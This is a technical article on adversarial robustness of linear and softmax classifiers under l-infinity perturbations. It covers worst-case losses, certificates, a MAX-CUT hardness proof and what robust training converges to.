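Limits on the inputs weaken the equivalence with l1 regularisation for both losses. If every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary cannot move a small fraction of the data arbitrarily far, and the penalty becomes an upper bound that the true worst case may not approach. The hinge problem remains a finite convex programme because hinge loss is piecewise linear. For logistic loss, the 2017 paper describes the restricted problem as intractable in general, but cites a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra that can solve it efficiently.

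## Three or more classes

With two classes, the adversary only has to lower a single margin. With K classes, there are K − 1 wrong classes, and changing one feature can raise the score of one wrong class while lowering another's. Cross-entropy and hinge loss can therefore have different worst-case perturbations. One common multiclass hinge loss still has an exact formula for the worst case, but cross-entropy doesn't.

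Let y now stand for the true class, one of K, and let s_k = w_k·x + b_k be the score of class k. For each wrong class k, define

g_k = s_k − s_y and v_k = w_k − w_y.

The gap g_k is negative when the true class is ahead of class k. The pairwise difference vector v_k determines how the gap responds to a perturbation, which changes it to g_k + v_k·δ. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(s_y) gives the cross-entropy at the perturbed input:

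log(1 + Σ_k exp(g_k + v_k·δ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If there is only one, this is the logistic loss with m = −g. Otherwise the loss depends on K − 1 gaps that all share the same δ.

The two-class result still applies to each gap on its own. The highest value that gap k reaches in the l-infinity ball is its peak,

a_k = g_k + ε‖v_k‖₁, reached at δ = ε·sign(v_k).

### Certificates for several classes

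The peaks alone determine robust accuracy. If every a_k is negative, no wrong class can match the true class's score anywhere in the ball. If some a_k is positive, its sign vector causes an error. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) accordingly defines the optimal attack as the one that maximises the largest gap over all wrong classes.

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, state the condition as a certificate, a proof that the prediction cannot change. They call it exact, although their proof covers only one direction, that negative peaks guarantee robustness. The other direction holds because the sign vector attains each peak. The certified radius of a correctly classified example is therefore its exact l-infinity distance to the nearest decision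 boundary:

min over k of −g_k/‖v_k‖₁.

The class with the second-highest score is not always the nearest one. If the gaps are −1 and −3 and the l1 norms of the difference vectors are 1 and 5, the distances are 1 and 0.6, so the class with the lower score can be reached with a smaller perturbation.

Steunou and colleagues apply the certificate to linear classifiers that take principal components as input. Sparse principal components use fewer of the original features, which tends to lower the norms ‖v_k‖₁. The researchers conclude that the certified radii increase, but that follows only if the gaps do not shrink by the same factor. In their experiments, which put a small nonlinear network after the projection, accuracy under attack fell more slowly with sparse components than with ordinary ones.

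### The Crammer–Singer hinge

Hinge loss has more than one multiclass version. The one that Crammer and Singer introduced in 2001 looks only at the wrong class with the highest score:

max(0, 1 + max over k of g_k).

It is zero when the true class is ahead of every other class by at least 1. The adversary's problem now has two maxima, one over perturbations and one over classes. Their order makes no difference, because either way the result is the largest value over all pairs of a perturbation and a class. With the maximum over δ taken first, each gap reaches its own peak, and the worst-case loss is

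max(0, 1 + max over k of (g_k + ε‖v_k‖₁)).

To find the perturbation, the adversary computes the peak for each wrong class and applies the sign vector of the class with the highest one. With ten classes, the adversary compares nine peaks per example. Unlike in the two-class case, two examples with the same label can need different sign vectors, but the adversary can still compute all the vectors in advance. For ten classes, 45 sign vectors are enough, one for each pair, because swapping the classes in a pair only flips the vector's sign.

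Shen and colleagues derive this formula for the last layer of a neural network and note that it is convex in the layer's weights, as it is with two classes. Training is still a linear programme, but a larger one, because it needs a variable for the absolute value of each entry of w_k − w_l for every pair of classes. The ten digits of MNIST require 45 × 784 = 35,280 of these variables.

Since this adversary maximises the largest gap, it causes an error whenever any perturbation in the ball can.

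### A sum over classes

Cross-entropy adds up a term for every wrong class, and the order of a maximum and a sum does matter. Maximising each term separately gives

log(1 + Σ_k exp(g_k + ε‖v_k‖₁)),

which lets every wrong class have its own perturbation. The real adversary has to use one δ for all of them, so this formula is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Mo and colleagues use it to train multinomial logit models, as softmax regression is called in travel research. They attribute the step to Jensen's inequality, but it needs only the fact that the maximum of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the maxima.

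Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that, with several softmax outputs, l1 weight decay treats each output as if the adversary could perturb it independently, although usually no single perturbation aligns with the weight vectors of all the classes.

A second way to write cross-entropy gives an exact expression for what the upper bound ignores. For any numbers z_k,

log(1 + Σ_k exp(z_k)) = max over p of [Σ_k p_k z_k + H(p)],

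where p is a probability distribution over all K classes and H(p) is its entropy, −Σ p log p. Shen and colleagues start from this identity before relaxing the problem to an upper bound. If we insert the perturbed gaps and maximise over δ first, the worst-case cross-entropy becomes

max over p of [Σ_k p_k g_k + H(p) + ε‖Σ_k p_k v_k‖₁].

The upper bound replaces the last term with ε·Σ_k p_k‖v_k‖₁. The two terms are equal if the difference vectors never have opposite signs in the same feature. Otherwise, positive and negative entries partly cancel in ‖Σ_k p_k v_k‖₁ but not in the upper bound.

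Entry j of v_k is the weight of class k on feature j minus the true class's weight. For a given feature, the nonzero entries have the same sign across classes k when the true class has the lowest or highest weight on that feature. This always holds with two classes, so the formula is exact there. If the classes' weights on a feature were in random order, it would hold with probability 2/K, or 1/5 for ten classes. Mo and colleagues give a stricter condition for zero error, that all classes have the same weights, but the error is also zero if the true class has the lowest or highest weight on every feature.

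### The size of the error

Mo and colleagues prove that the upper bound exceeds the true worst case by at most KεM, where M is the largest of the norms ‖v_k‖₁. Their argument also gives the tighter limit εM. Raising every gap by at most εM multiplies each exponential by at most exp(εM), so the upper bound is at most εM above the clean loss. The true worst case is never below the clean loss, so the upper bound exceeds it by at most εM.

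That limit is useful only when ε is small. For large ε, Mo and colleagues argue informally that training will shrink the weights. A different argument needs no assumption about training. Let a be the highest peak. The sign vector of the class with that peak gives a loss of at least log(1 + exp(a)), while the upper bound is at most log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(a)). The difference is less than log(K − 1) for any weights and any radius. The value of log(K − 1) is 0.69 for three classes and 2.20 for ten.

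By the same argument, an adversary who tries the K − 1 sign vectors and keeps the one with the highest cross-entropy always comes within log(K − 1) of the maximum.

The upper bound is convex in the weights, so training on it is tractable. Mo and colleagues tested training with an l2 ball on travel-choice data with errors in the test features. Test accuracy rose from 54.0% to 56.5%, averaged over 30 runs, while training accuracy fell from 59.1% to 58.5%. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) builds a similar bound for neural networks, but it also requires estimating the largest gap for each class, which adds a source of error that linear classifiers do not have.

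### The Weston–Watkins hinge

The difficulty comes from the sum rather than from the exponentials, and another multiclass hinge loss has it too. The Weston–Watkins hinge penalises every wrong class that comes within 1 of the true class:

Σ_k max(0, 1 + g_k).

With two classes, the Weston–Watkins hinge equals the Crammer–Singer hinge. With more, the adversary must choose one perturbation to increase several terms at once, as with cross-entropy. Replacing each score gap by its own maximum therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which for K classes can be up to K − 1 times the true value.

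### A one-step attack that goes the wrong way

For cross-entropy, the one-step sign attack uses the gradient

Σ_k p_k v_k,

where p_k is the softmax probability of wrong class k at the unperturbed input. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, give an equivalent formula and point out that it is not the most direct way to change the label. With two classes, p_k is a positive factor that the sign function removes. With more, the probabilities decide which class prevails where the difference vectors disagree.

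The attack can fail even with one feature. Take two wrong classes with gaps g = (0, −3) and difference vectors v = (1, −5), and let ε = 1. The probabilities of the wrong classes are 0.488 and 0.024, so the gradient is 0.488 × 1 − 0.024 × 5 = 0.366. Because the gradient is positive, the attack chooses δ = +1.

| δ | Gaps | Cross-entropy | Crammer–Singer | Weston–Watkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, 2 | 2.17 | 3 | 3 |
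| 0 | 0, −3 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1, −8 | 1.31 | 2 | 2 |

The worst case is δ = −1 for all three losses. At the unperturbed input, the second wrong class is so far behind that it has little influence on the gradient, but its gap grows five times as fast as the first wrong class's gap. The upper bound on the cross-entropy is 2.41 because it allows the first gap to rise to 1 and the second to 2 at the same time.

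The gradients of both hinge losses also point to +1, since only the first wrong class contributes to them at δ = 0. A single gradient step therefore cannot replace the exact Crammer–Singer formula, which requires comparing all K − 1 sign vectors. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose this comparison as an attack, treating a network as approximately linear near the input. They describe it as picking the class whose gap changes most, but their formula maximises the gap after the perturbation. The formula is correct, because a class's gap can change a great deal without becoming the largest.

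Taking more steps from the same starting point does not help. The cross-entropy is convex in δ and has its minimum at δ ≈ −0.23, so an attack that follows the gradient from 0 stays to the right of the minimum. About 38% of uniformly random starting points are to the left of it and lead to the true worst case.

A single step still raises the cross-entropy of a linear classifier by at least ε times the l1 norm of the gradient, because a convex function is never below its tangent. In the example, this lower bound is 0.37 and the actual increase is 0.60. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one step with ε = 0.25 gave a ten-class softmax classifier without hidden layers an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST, so an exact attack could have added at most 0.1 percentage points.

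### The highest cross-entropy without an error

Even an adversary who finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy can fail to change the label. Take two features and two wrong classes, with ε = 1 and

- g₁ = −1 and v₁ = (1, −0.1)
- g₂ = −1.1 and v₂ = (0, 1).

The losses at the four corners of the square are:

| δ | Gaps | Cross-entropy | Crammer–Singer | Weston–Watkins | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
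| (1, 1) | −0.1, −0.1 | 1.033 | 0.9 | 1.8 | correct |
| (1, −1) | 0.1, −2.1 | 0.801 | 1.1 | 1.1 | wrong |
| (−1, 1) | −2.1, −0.1 | 0.707 | 0.9 | 0.9 | correct |
| (−1, −1) | −1.9, −2.1 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 | correct |

Cross-entropy and the Weston–Watkins hinge are highest at (1, 1), where both wrong classes score close to the true class but not above it. The Crammer–Singer hinge is highest at (1, −1), where the first wrong class scores above the true class at the expense of the second wrong class's score. The upper bound on the cross-entropy is 1.102, slightly above the true maximum of 1.033.

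Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. At (1, 1) that probability is 0.356, and the two wrong classes have 0.322 each. At (1, −1) the true class has a higher probability, 0.449, but one wrong class has 0.496.

How far the two criteria can disagree depends on the number of classes. A misclassified input has a true-class probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least log 2. On a correctly classified input, the true class has the highest of K probabilities, which is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy is at most log K. Three cases follow for the maximum in the ball:

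- Below log 2, no perturbation in the ball causes an error.
- Above log K, the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy causes an error.
- Between the two, that perturbation may leave the label correct although another one would change it.

For two classes, log K equals log 2, so the uncertain range disappears. In the example, 1.033 lies between log 2 = 0.693 and log 3 = 1.099.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both ends of this range with hypothetical probabilities. With ten classes, the true class can have a probability of only 0.11 and still rank first, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. If the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An adversary maximizing cross-entropy who could produce either outcome would choose the first, where the prediction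 is correct.

They also give a linear example with an l2 ball of radius 0.8. The three scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the input is (0, −1), and the first class is the true one. Cross-entropy is highest at δ = (0, 0.8), where it is 0.970. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction is still correct. At δ = (0.57, 0.57) the loss is lower, at 0.920, but the prediction is wrong because the third class scores 0.57 and the first scores 0.43.

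This example would not work in a box of the same radius. Under the l2 limit, changing the first feature leaves less room to change the second, and changing the second brings both wrong classes closer. In the box, the adversary can change both features by the full 0.8, and the corner with the highest cross-entropy also changes the label. For an l-infinity adversary to miss an error in this way, the difference vectors must have opposite signs in some feature, as −0.1 and 1 do in the second feature of the square example. If they never do, one sign vector maximises every gap and therefore all the losses.

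### Separate objectives for attack and training

Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker and the trainer should optimise different functions. Their attacker maximises the gap for each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest gap. The trainer then minimises the cross-entropy at that perturbation. In tests on neural networks, their attack matched Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks and ran 5.11 times as fast on average.

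For a linear classifier, each of the K − 1 attacks takes one exact step, so this is the better way to evaluate robustness. The case for using it in training is less clear. If the inner maximum is exact, a worst-case cross-entropy below log 2 proves that the ball contains no error, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they argue that this objective, the usual one, provides no guarantee of robustness. The guarantee fails when the attack used in training doesn't find the maximum, as happened with the one-step attack in the one-feature example.

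Their objective is also no longer convex. The worst-case cross-entropy is still convex in the weights, as with two classes, and therefore continuous, but the cross-entropy at a perturbation chosen by another criterion can jump. In the square example, suppose the second entry of v₁ rises from slightly below zero to slightly above it. The sign vector for the first wrong class then flips in that feature, and the second wrong class's gap jumps from −2.1 to −0.1. This raises the trainer's loss from 0.753 to 1.066, although the weights have hardly changed.

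### Why no general formula is likely

Cross-entropy is convex in δ, and a convex function attains its maximum over a box at a corner, a standard fact that *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* (2018) uses. The adversary therefore only needs to search the corners, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d of them. The signs of w identify the worst corner when there are two classes, but with many classes, finding it is as hard as a well-known graph problem.

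A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. MAX-CUT is the problem of dividing the points into two groups (a cut) so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. *Maximum-Likelihood Network Reconstruction for SIS Processes is NP-Hard* (2018) credits Garey and colleagues with proving that deciding whether a cut of a given size exists is NP-complete.

Any graph can be turned into a softmax classifier whose worst-case perturbation solves MAX-CUT:

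1. Make one feature for every point of the graph, and let ε = 1. A corner of the box gives each point the value +1 or −1, which divides the points into two groups.
2. For every edge between points i and j, add two wrong classes, one with v = e_i − e_j and one with v = e_j − e_i. Here e_i is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.
3. Set all the gaps to zero.

If i and j are in the same group, δ_i − δ_j is zero and the edge's two classes contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the sum. If the edge is cut, the difference is ±2 and they contribute e² + e^(−2), or about 7.52. With E edges, of which c are cut, the cross-entropy is

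log(1 + 2E + 5.52c).

The cross-entropy increases with the number of cut edges, c, so the perturbation that maximizes it gives the largest cut. An algorithm that solved the adversary's problem in polynomial time for any number of classes would therefore also solve MAX-CUT in polynomial time, so the adversary's problem is NP-hard. The same construction works for the Weston–Watkins hinge loss, where an uncut edge adds 2 to the loss and a cut edge adds 3.

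A triangle has three points and three edges, which gives seven classes, two for each edge and one more. At most two edges can be cut, so the worst-case cross-entropy is log(1 + 6 + 11.05) = 2.89, compared with log 7 = 1.95 at the unperturbed input. The upper bound is 3.81. The one-step attack does not increase the loss, because the two classes of each edge have equal probability and their contributions to the gradient cancel, leaving a gradient of zero.

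Approximating the loss is also hard. *Quantifying Variational Approximation for the Log-Partition Function* (2021) cites a theorem by Håstad that approximating the largest cut to within any factor better than 16/17 is NP-hard. The largest cut contains at least half of a graph's edges, so these edges always make up a substantial part of the sum in the formula. At least for large graphs, an estimate of the worst-case cross-entropy accurate to 0.01 would therefore give the size of the largest cut to within a factor better than 16/17, so finding such an estimate is NP-hard too.

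The hardness lies in computing the loss, not in determining whether a perturbation can cause an error. If all the gaps in the construction are −3 instead of zero, every peak is −1. The certificate then proves that no perturbation changes the label, and the Crammer–Singer hinge is zero throughout the ball. The worst-case cross-entropy still depends on the largest cut and is as hard to compute as before.

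MAX-CUT also appears in the work of Raghunathan and colleagues. Their bound for networks with one hidden layer leads to a similar optimisation problem even with two classes, because of the choice of which hidden units are active. They relax it to a convex problem, and on MNIST they obtained a network certified to have at most 35% test error under any attack with ε = 0.1.

### Related results in geometric programming

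Engineers had already encountered the same worst-case problem in geometric programming, a method used in circuit design and other fields. Its constraints limit functions log(Σ exp(z_k)), where each z_k is linear in the unknowns. In *Tractable approximate robust geometric programming*, Hsiung, Kim and Boyd (2007) wanted these constraints to hold for every value of uncertain data, and left open whether an exact tractable method exists.

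Hsiung and colleagues replace the sum with the maximum of a set of linear functions, which can approximate a convex function as closely as desired. The order of the maxima can then be exchanged, as in the Crammer–Singer hinge. For two exponentials, the larger exponent is within log 2 of the logarithm of their sum, and more linear pieces reduce the error. The number of pieces needed grows rapidly with the number of exponentials, so the method splits long sums into a chain of two-term constraints, which makes the result more pessimistic.

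Chassein and Goerigk answered the open question negatively in *Robust Geometric Programming is co-NP hard*. They start from the problem of dividing whole numbers a₁, …, a_N into two groups with equal sums. The uncertain values u_l lie between −1 and 1 and must satisfy Σ a_l u_l = 0. The constraint limits Σ (2^(u_l) + 2^(−u_l)), which is largest when every u_l is −1 or 1. Some choice of −1s and 1s satisfies the equation exactly when the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

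The uncertainty set in that proof is a box cut by a hyperplane. The hyperplane is necessary because without it, each u_l could be set to −1 or 1 independently and the maximum would be obvious. The result therefore doesn't settle the question for an l-infinity ball, which is a plain box like the one in the MAX-CUT construction.

### An exact method for few classes

The construction from MAX-CUT needs two classes per edge, so the number of classes K grows with the number of features. If K is small and fixed, the adversary can find the exact maximum in polynomial time, because most corners of the box cannot be the worst case.

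At the worst corner, no permitted change can raise the loss, so every δ_j must have the same sign as entry j of the gradient there. The gradient is a combination of the difference vectors with positive weights, so

δ = ε·sign(Σ_k p_k v_k) for some positive p_k.

The adversary doesn't know the p_k in advance but can go through all the sign patterns they produce. With three classes, only the relative weight of v₁ and v₂ affects the signs, so the candidates are

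δ = ε·sign(t·v₁ + (1 − t)·v₂), with t between 0 and 1.

As t rises from 0 to 1, each coordinate changes sign at most once. A coordinate in which v₁ and v₂ have opposite signs does so at t = v₂ⱼ/(v₂ⱼ − v₁ⱼ), and the others keep their sign. The method is then:

1. Compute the values of t at which coordinates change sign, and sort them.
2. Start with the signs of v₂, taking the sign of v₁ wherever v₂ is zero.
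3. Flip the coordinates in order, updating v₁·δ and v₂·δ after each flip.
4. Compute the cross-entropy from the two updated gaps each time, and keep the corner with the highest value.

There are at most d + 1 candidates, so for 784 pixels the adversary checks at most 785 corners instead of 2^784. Sorting takes most of the time. The candidates depend on the weights and the true class but not on x, so the adversary needs only one list per class for all the examples.

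In the square example, t·v₁ + (1 − t)·v₂ = (t, 1 − 1.1t). The first entry is positive for every t above 0, and the second changes sign at t = 0.909, so the only candidates are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cross-entropies of 1.033 and 0.801. In the one-feature example, the sign changes at t = 5/6. The softmax probabilities at the unperturbed input correspond to t = 0.95, which is above 5/6, so the one-step attack returned the wrong sign, +1.

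With K classes, the K − 1 gaps that a perturbation can produce form a polytope in K − 1 dimensions, and the loss is highest at one of its vertices. The number of vertices grows at most in proportion to d^(K−2), so it is enough to check that number of corners of the box. The same corners work for the Weston–Watkins hinge, because it too is convex and never falls as a gap rises. Four classes and 784 pixels give about 600,000 candidates, which is still practical to check. For ten classes, d^(K−2) is about 10²³, so the method is impractical for all ten MNIST digits together.

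General-purpose solvers can also find the exact answer for small problems. *Global Nonconvex Optimization with Integer Variables* (2025) reports tests on maximising log(Σ exp(x_i)) under linear constraints, with 10 to 50 variables. When some of the variables could take only two values, the solver BARON needed less than 0.1 seconds for each of the five problems. An image with 784 pixels gives a far larger problem, for which a practical adversary would instead use the K − 1 sign vectors, with their guarantee of log(K − 1).

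## What training on each objective converges to

With two classes, both robust objectives are convex, but the solution depends on ε. Each objective may keep decreasing towards its lowest value as the weights grow without bound, infinitely many weight vectors may minimize it, or its minimum may be at w = 0, where the classifier ignores its input. Logistic and hinge loss change behaviour at the same two values of ε.

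The analysis is simplest without a bias term. Set b = 0 and write z_i = y_i x_i, so that example i has margin w·z_i and robust margin w·z_i − ε‖w‖₁. Let z̄ be the average of the z_i. The two radii are

γ = max over ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 of min_i w·z_i and μ = ‖z̄‖∞.

If the data are linearly separable, γ is the largest l-infinity distance that a linear classifier can keep between its decision boundary and the nearest training example while separating the data. Otherwise, γ is zero. The other radius, μ, is the largest absolute value of any coordinate of the average.

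Since the smallest of several numbers is at most their average, Hölder's inequality gives

min_i w·z_i ≤ w·z̄ ≤ ‖w‖₁·‖z̄‖∞ ≤ μ

for every w with ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Therefore γ ≤ μ.

### Three ranges of the radius

Suppose first that ε < γ. The w with ‖w‖₁ = 1 that attains γ then has robust margins of at least γ − ε, so multiplying it by 1/(γ − ε) brings the hinge objective to zero. The logistic objective approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so it has no minimiser.

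If ε is above γ, then for every w some example has a robust margin of at most −(ε − γ)‖w‖₁. Under either loss, that example adds at least (ε − γ)‖w‖₁/n to the objective. Both objectives therefore grow without bound as ‖w‖₁ grows, so each has a minimiser at finite weights.

Whether that minimiser is zero depends on μ. At w = 0 every robust margin is zero, where the hinge loss has slope −1 and the logistic loss has slope −1/2. The norm ‖w‖₁ has a corner there, and its subgradients are all the vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The subgradients of the robust objective at w = 0 are therefore

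a·(−z̄ + εs), with every entry of s between −1 and 1,

where a is 1 for hinge loss and 1/2 for logistic loss. A convex function has its minimum wherever zero is a subgradient. Here that requires z̄ = εs for some permitted s, which is possible exactly when ε ≥ μ. The minimisers are thus nonzero for ε between γ and μ, and w = 0 is optimal from μ on. The loss affects only the factor a, which is why both losses have the same threshold.

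Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved the change at γ for the exponential loss, exp(−m). They also showed that when ε is above γ, robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with a norm penalty. For the l-infinity ball, exp(−m_i + ε‖w‖₁) is the product of exp(−m_i) and exp(ε‖w‖₁), so the logarithm of the robust objective is the logarithm of the ordinary objective plus ε‖w‖₁. The logistic loss does not factor in this way.

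They also state that the minimiser above γ is unique. For the l-infinity ball, uniqueness needs a further condition, because if two features are identical, moving weight from one to the other changes neither the scores nor ‖w‖₁, as long as both weights keep the same sign.

### One feature and two examples

A single feature with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 3 gives γ = 1 and μ = 2. For positive w, the robust margins are (1 − ε)w and (3 − ε)w. A negative w only increases the loss.

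| ε | Robust margins | Hinge minimisers | Lowest hinge objective | Logistic minimiser | Lowest logistic objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5w, 2.5w | every w ≥ 2 | 0 | none, w grows without limit | 0, as a limit |
| 1 | 0, 2w | every w ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 | none, w grows without limit | 0.347, as a limit |
| 1.5 | −0.5w, 1.5w | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.91 | 0.587 |
| 2 | −w, w | every w from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |
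| 2.5 | −1.5w, 0.5w | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 |

At ε = 1.5, increasing w lowers the first example's robust margin and raises the second's. The total hinge loss falls at rate 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 until w = 2/3, where the second example's robust margin reaches 1 and its hinge loss reaches zero. The total then rises at rate 0.5, so the hinge minimiser is w = 2/3. The second example's logistic loss keeps falling past a robust margin of 1, so the logistic minimiser is larger. It solves 0.5·σ(0.5w) = 1.5·σ(−1.5w).

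The rows for ε = 1 and ε = 2 are the boundary cases. The hinge objective has intervals of minimisers there because it is piecewise linear and one of its pieces is flat. At ε = 1 the first example's robust margin stays at zero, so neither objective can approach zero.

With one feature, every positive w gives the same predictions, so the difference between 2/3 and 0.91 doesn't affect accuracy. With several features, the two losses can also lead to different ratios between the weights.

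### Weighted averages and zero weights

The minimisers have a simple description in terms of weighted averages of the training examples. Let β_i be the steepness of the loss at example i's robust margin. For logistic loss, β_i = σ(ε‖w‖₁ − w·z_i). For hinge loss, β_i is 1 if the robust margin is below 1 and 0 if it is above 1, and it can be anything in between if the robust margin equals 1. Let z̃ be the average of the z_i with weights β_i. Unless all the β_i are zero, w minimises the robust objective exactly when

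- z̃_j = ε·sign(w_j) for every feature with w_j ≠ 0, and
- |z̃_j| ≤ ε for every feature with w_j = 0.

In the one-feature case at ε = 1.5, the logistic β₁ and β₂ are about 0.61 and 0.20. The average of 1 and 3 weighted by these values is 1.5, which equals ε as required. The hinge minimiser has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 1/3, which give the same average.

This condition also explains the two thresholds. By linear-programming duality, γ is the smallest l-infinity norm that any weighted average of the z_i can have. If ε is below γ, every weighted average has a norm above ε, so the condition can hold only if every β is zero. The logistic β are always positive, so the logistic objective has no minimiser. The hinge β can all be zero, which happens when the hinge loss is zero. At w = 0 the β are all equal under either loss, so the weighted average is z̄, whose norm is μ.

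Sparsity, meaning that many weights are exactly zero, follows from the inequality in the condition. A feature whose weighted average lies strictly between −ε and ε keeps a weight of zero even if the data change slightly. An l2 ball gives no such range, because the derivative of ‖w‖₂ with respect to w_j is w_j/‖w‖₂, which is exactly 0 when w_j = 0 and some other weight is nonzero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) showed that l-infinity attacks also lead to sparse solutions in regression.

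Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, asked when such zeros fall on irrelevant features. They assumed the labels follow a logistic model with a fixed number of features, some of which are irrelevant (their true weight is zero), and let the number of examples n grow. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the limiting distribution of the estimated weights puts positive probability on exact zeros for the irrelevant features. If ε shrinks faster, the adversary has no effect on the limiting distribution and the zeros disappear. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias that the adversary causes outweighs the sampling error. Under ℓp balls with p between 1 and infinity, exact zeros do not appear at any of these speeds.

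Because a positive probability of finding the relevant features is not a guarantee, Xie and Huo proposed a two-step version that first fits an ordinary model and then uses its weights to set a separate perturbation limit for each feature. With suitable limits, this version picks out the relevant features with a probability that approaches 1. Their theory requires a loss with a continuous second derivative, so it covers logistic regression but not hinge loss.

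### The direction of the logistic weights

When ε is below γ, logistic weights grow forever, so only their direction can converge. Many directions can drive the loss to zero. Gradient descent picks one of them, a tendency known as implicit bias. The chosen direction is that of the robust maximum-margin classifier ŵ, which solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂², subject to w·z_i − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every example i.

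Equivalently, among all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1, this direction maximizes the smallest robust margin. An ordinary support vector machine would find the same direction if it were trained on every point of every box instead of only the recorded examples.

The gradient shows why. With step size η, one step of gradient descent adds

(η/n)·Σ_i β_i·(z_i − εs)

to the weights, where s is a subgradient of ‖w‖₁. Each z_i − εs is an example after the worst-case perturbation, multiplied by its label. Once the robust margins are large, β_i is close to exp(−robust margin). An example with a robust margin of 10 then counts about 7 times as much as one with 12. After the weights have doubled, the same examples have robust margins of 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. In the long run, nearly all of the growth comes from the examples with the smallest robust margins.

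The weights therefore line up with a sum of those perturbed examples, with nonnegative coefficients. The optimality conditions for ŵ have the same form:

ŵ = Σ_i α_i(z_i − εs), with α_i ≥ 0, and α_i > 0 only if example i has a robust margin of exactly 1.

Li and colleagues offer this argument as intuition, because it assumes that the direction converges, and they prove convergence separately. The l2 norm comes from the algorithm, since gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient itself. Li and colleagues cite Gunasekar and colleagues, who showed earlier that steepest descent in another norm maximises a different kind of margin on unperturbed data.

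For an l2 adversary, robust training leaves the limiting direction unchanged, because every w of Euclidean length 1 loses the same margin, ε. An l-infinity adversary lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which varies among these vectors, so the direction can change. Li and colleagues add that, as ε rises towards γ, the limiting classifier approaches the one with the largest l-infinity distance to the nearest example.

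Feng and Paudice give a data set on which the ordinary and robust directions differ. It has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and ε = 1/4. Ordinary logistic training converges to the direction of the point nearest to the origin on the segment between the examples. That point is (1/2, 1/4), so the direction is (2, 1)/√5. When the weights are positive, the adversary subtracts 1/4 from every coordinate, which moves the examples to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The nearest point is then (1/4, 0), so the robust direction is (1, 0).

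On these data γ and μ both equal 1/2, so there is no middle range. Both robust losses can be driven to zero for ε < 1/2, and w = 0 is optimal for ε ≥ 1/2.

The second weight disappears from the robust direction because of the same kind of threshold as before. Let A be the sum of the α_i, and let z̃ now be the average of the examples weighted by α_i. The optimality conditions give

ŵ_j = A·sign(z̃_j)·max(0, |z̃_j| − ε).

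This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves each coordinate towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. Here α₁ = 16 and α₂ = 0, so z̃ is the first example, (1/2, 1/4). Soft-thresholding at 1/4 gives (1/4, 0), and multiplying by 16 gives ŵ = (4, 0). Feng and Paudice prove the formula for a training set of one example. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* proves that, for normally distributed features with equal variances, the most robust weights come from soft-thresholding the class mean. In a finite training set, the weighted average of the examples nearest the boundary replaces the class mean.

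Li and colleagues tested l-infinity training for 500,000 steps on four points in the plane, with ε = 0.5. The robust and ordinary directions are both (0, 1) for these points, so the experiment illustrates convergence but does not show that the adversary changes the direction.

### Where hinge training stops

The robust hinge gradient is zero once every robust margin is above 1, so training stops. On the data of Feng and Paudice, the robust margins are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4 when the weights are nonnegative, so every w with w₁ ≥ 4 and w₂ ≥ 0 has zero robust hinge loss. The starting point and the step size determine which of these solutions training reaches.

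With very small steps from w = 0, both examples contribute at first, and the weights move along (2, 1) to (2.67, 1.33). There the second example's robust margin reaches 1, so only the first example still contributes, and it raises w₁ to 4. If training starts from (0, 8) instead, only w₁ changes, and training stops at (4, 8).

| Training | Final weights or direction | Smallest robust margin, scaled to ‖w‖₂ = 1 | l-infinity distance to the nearest example |
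|---|---|---|---|
| Robust logistic | (1, 0), as a limit | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Robust hinge from (0, 0) | (4, 1.33) | 0.237 | 0.438 |
| Ordinary logistic | (2, 1), as a limit | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Robust hinge from (0, 8) | (4, 8) | 0.112 | 0.333 |

Both hinge classifiers are robust at the training radius of 0.25, but the one that started from (0, 8) has a smaller l-infinity margin than even the ordinary logistic classifier. In general, zero robust hinge loss guarantees an l-infinity margin of at least ε + 1/‖w‖₁, which is barely more than ε if the weights are large.

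One advantage of stopping early is a limit on the number of training steps. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved such a limit for the loss max(0, −m), a hinge loss with its threshold at 0 instead of 1. Their proof assumes perturbations in an l2 ball of radius ε, inputs of length at most 1, and updates on one example at a time. If γ₂ is the largest Euclidean distance that a linear classifier can keep from the nearest example, training makes at most ((1 + ε)/(γ₂ − ε))² updates.

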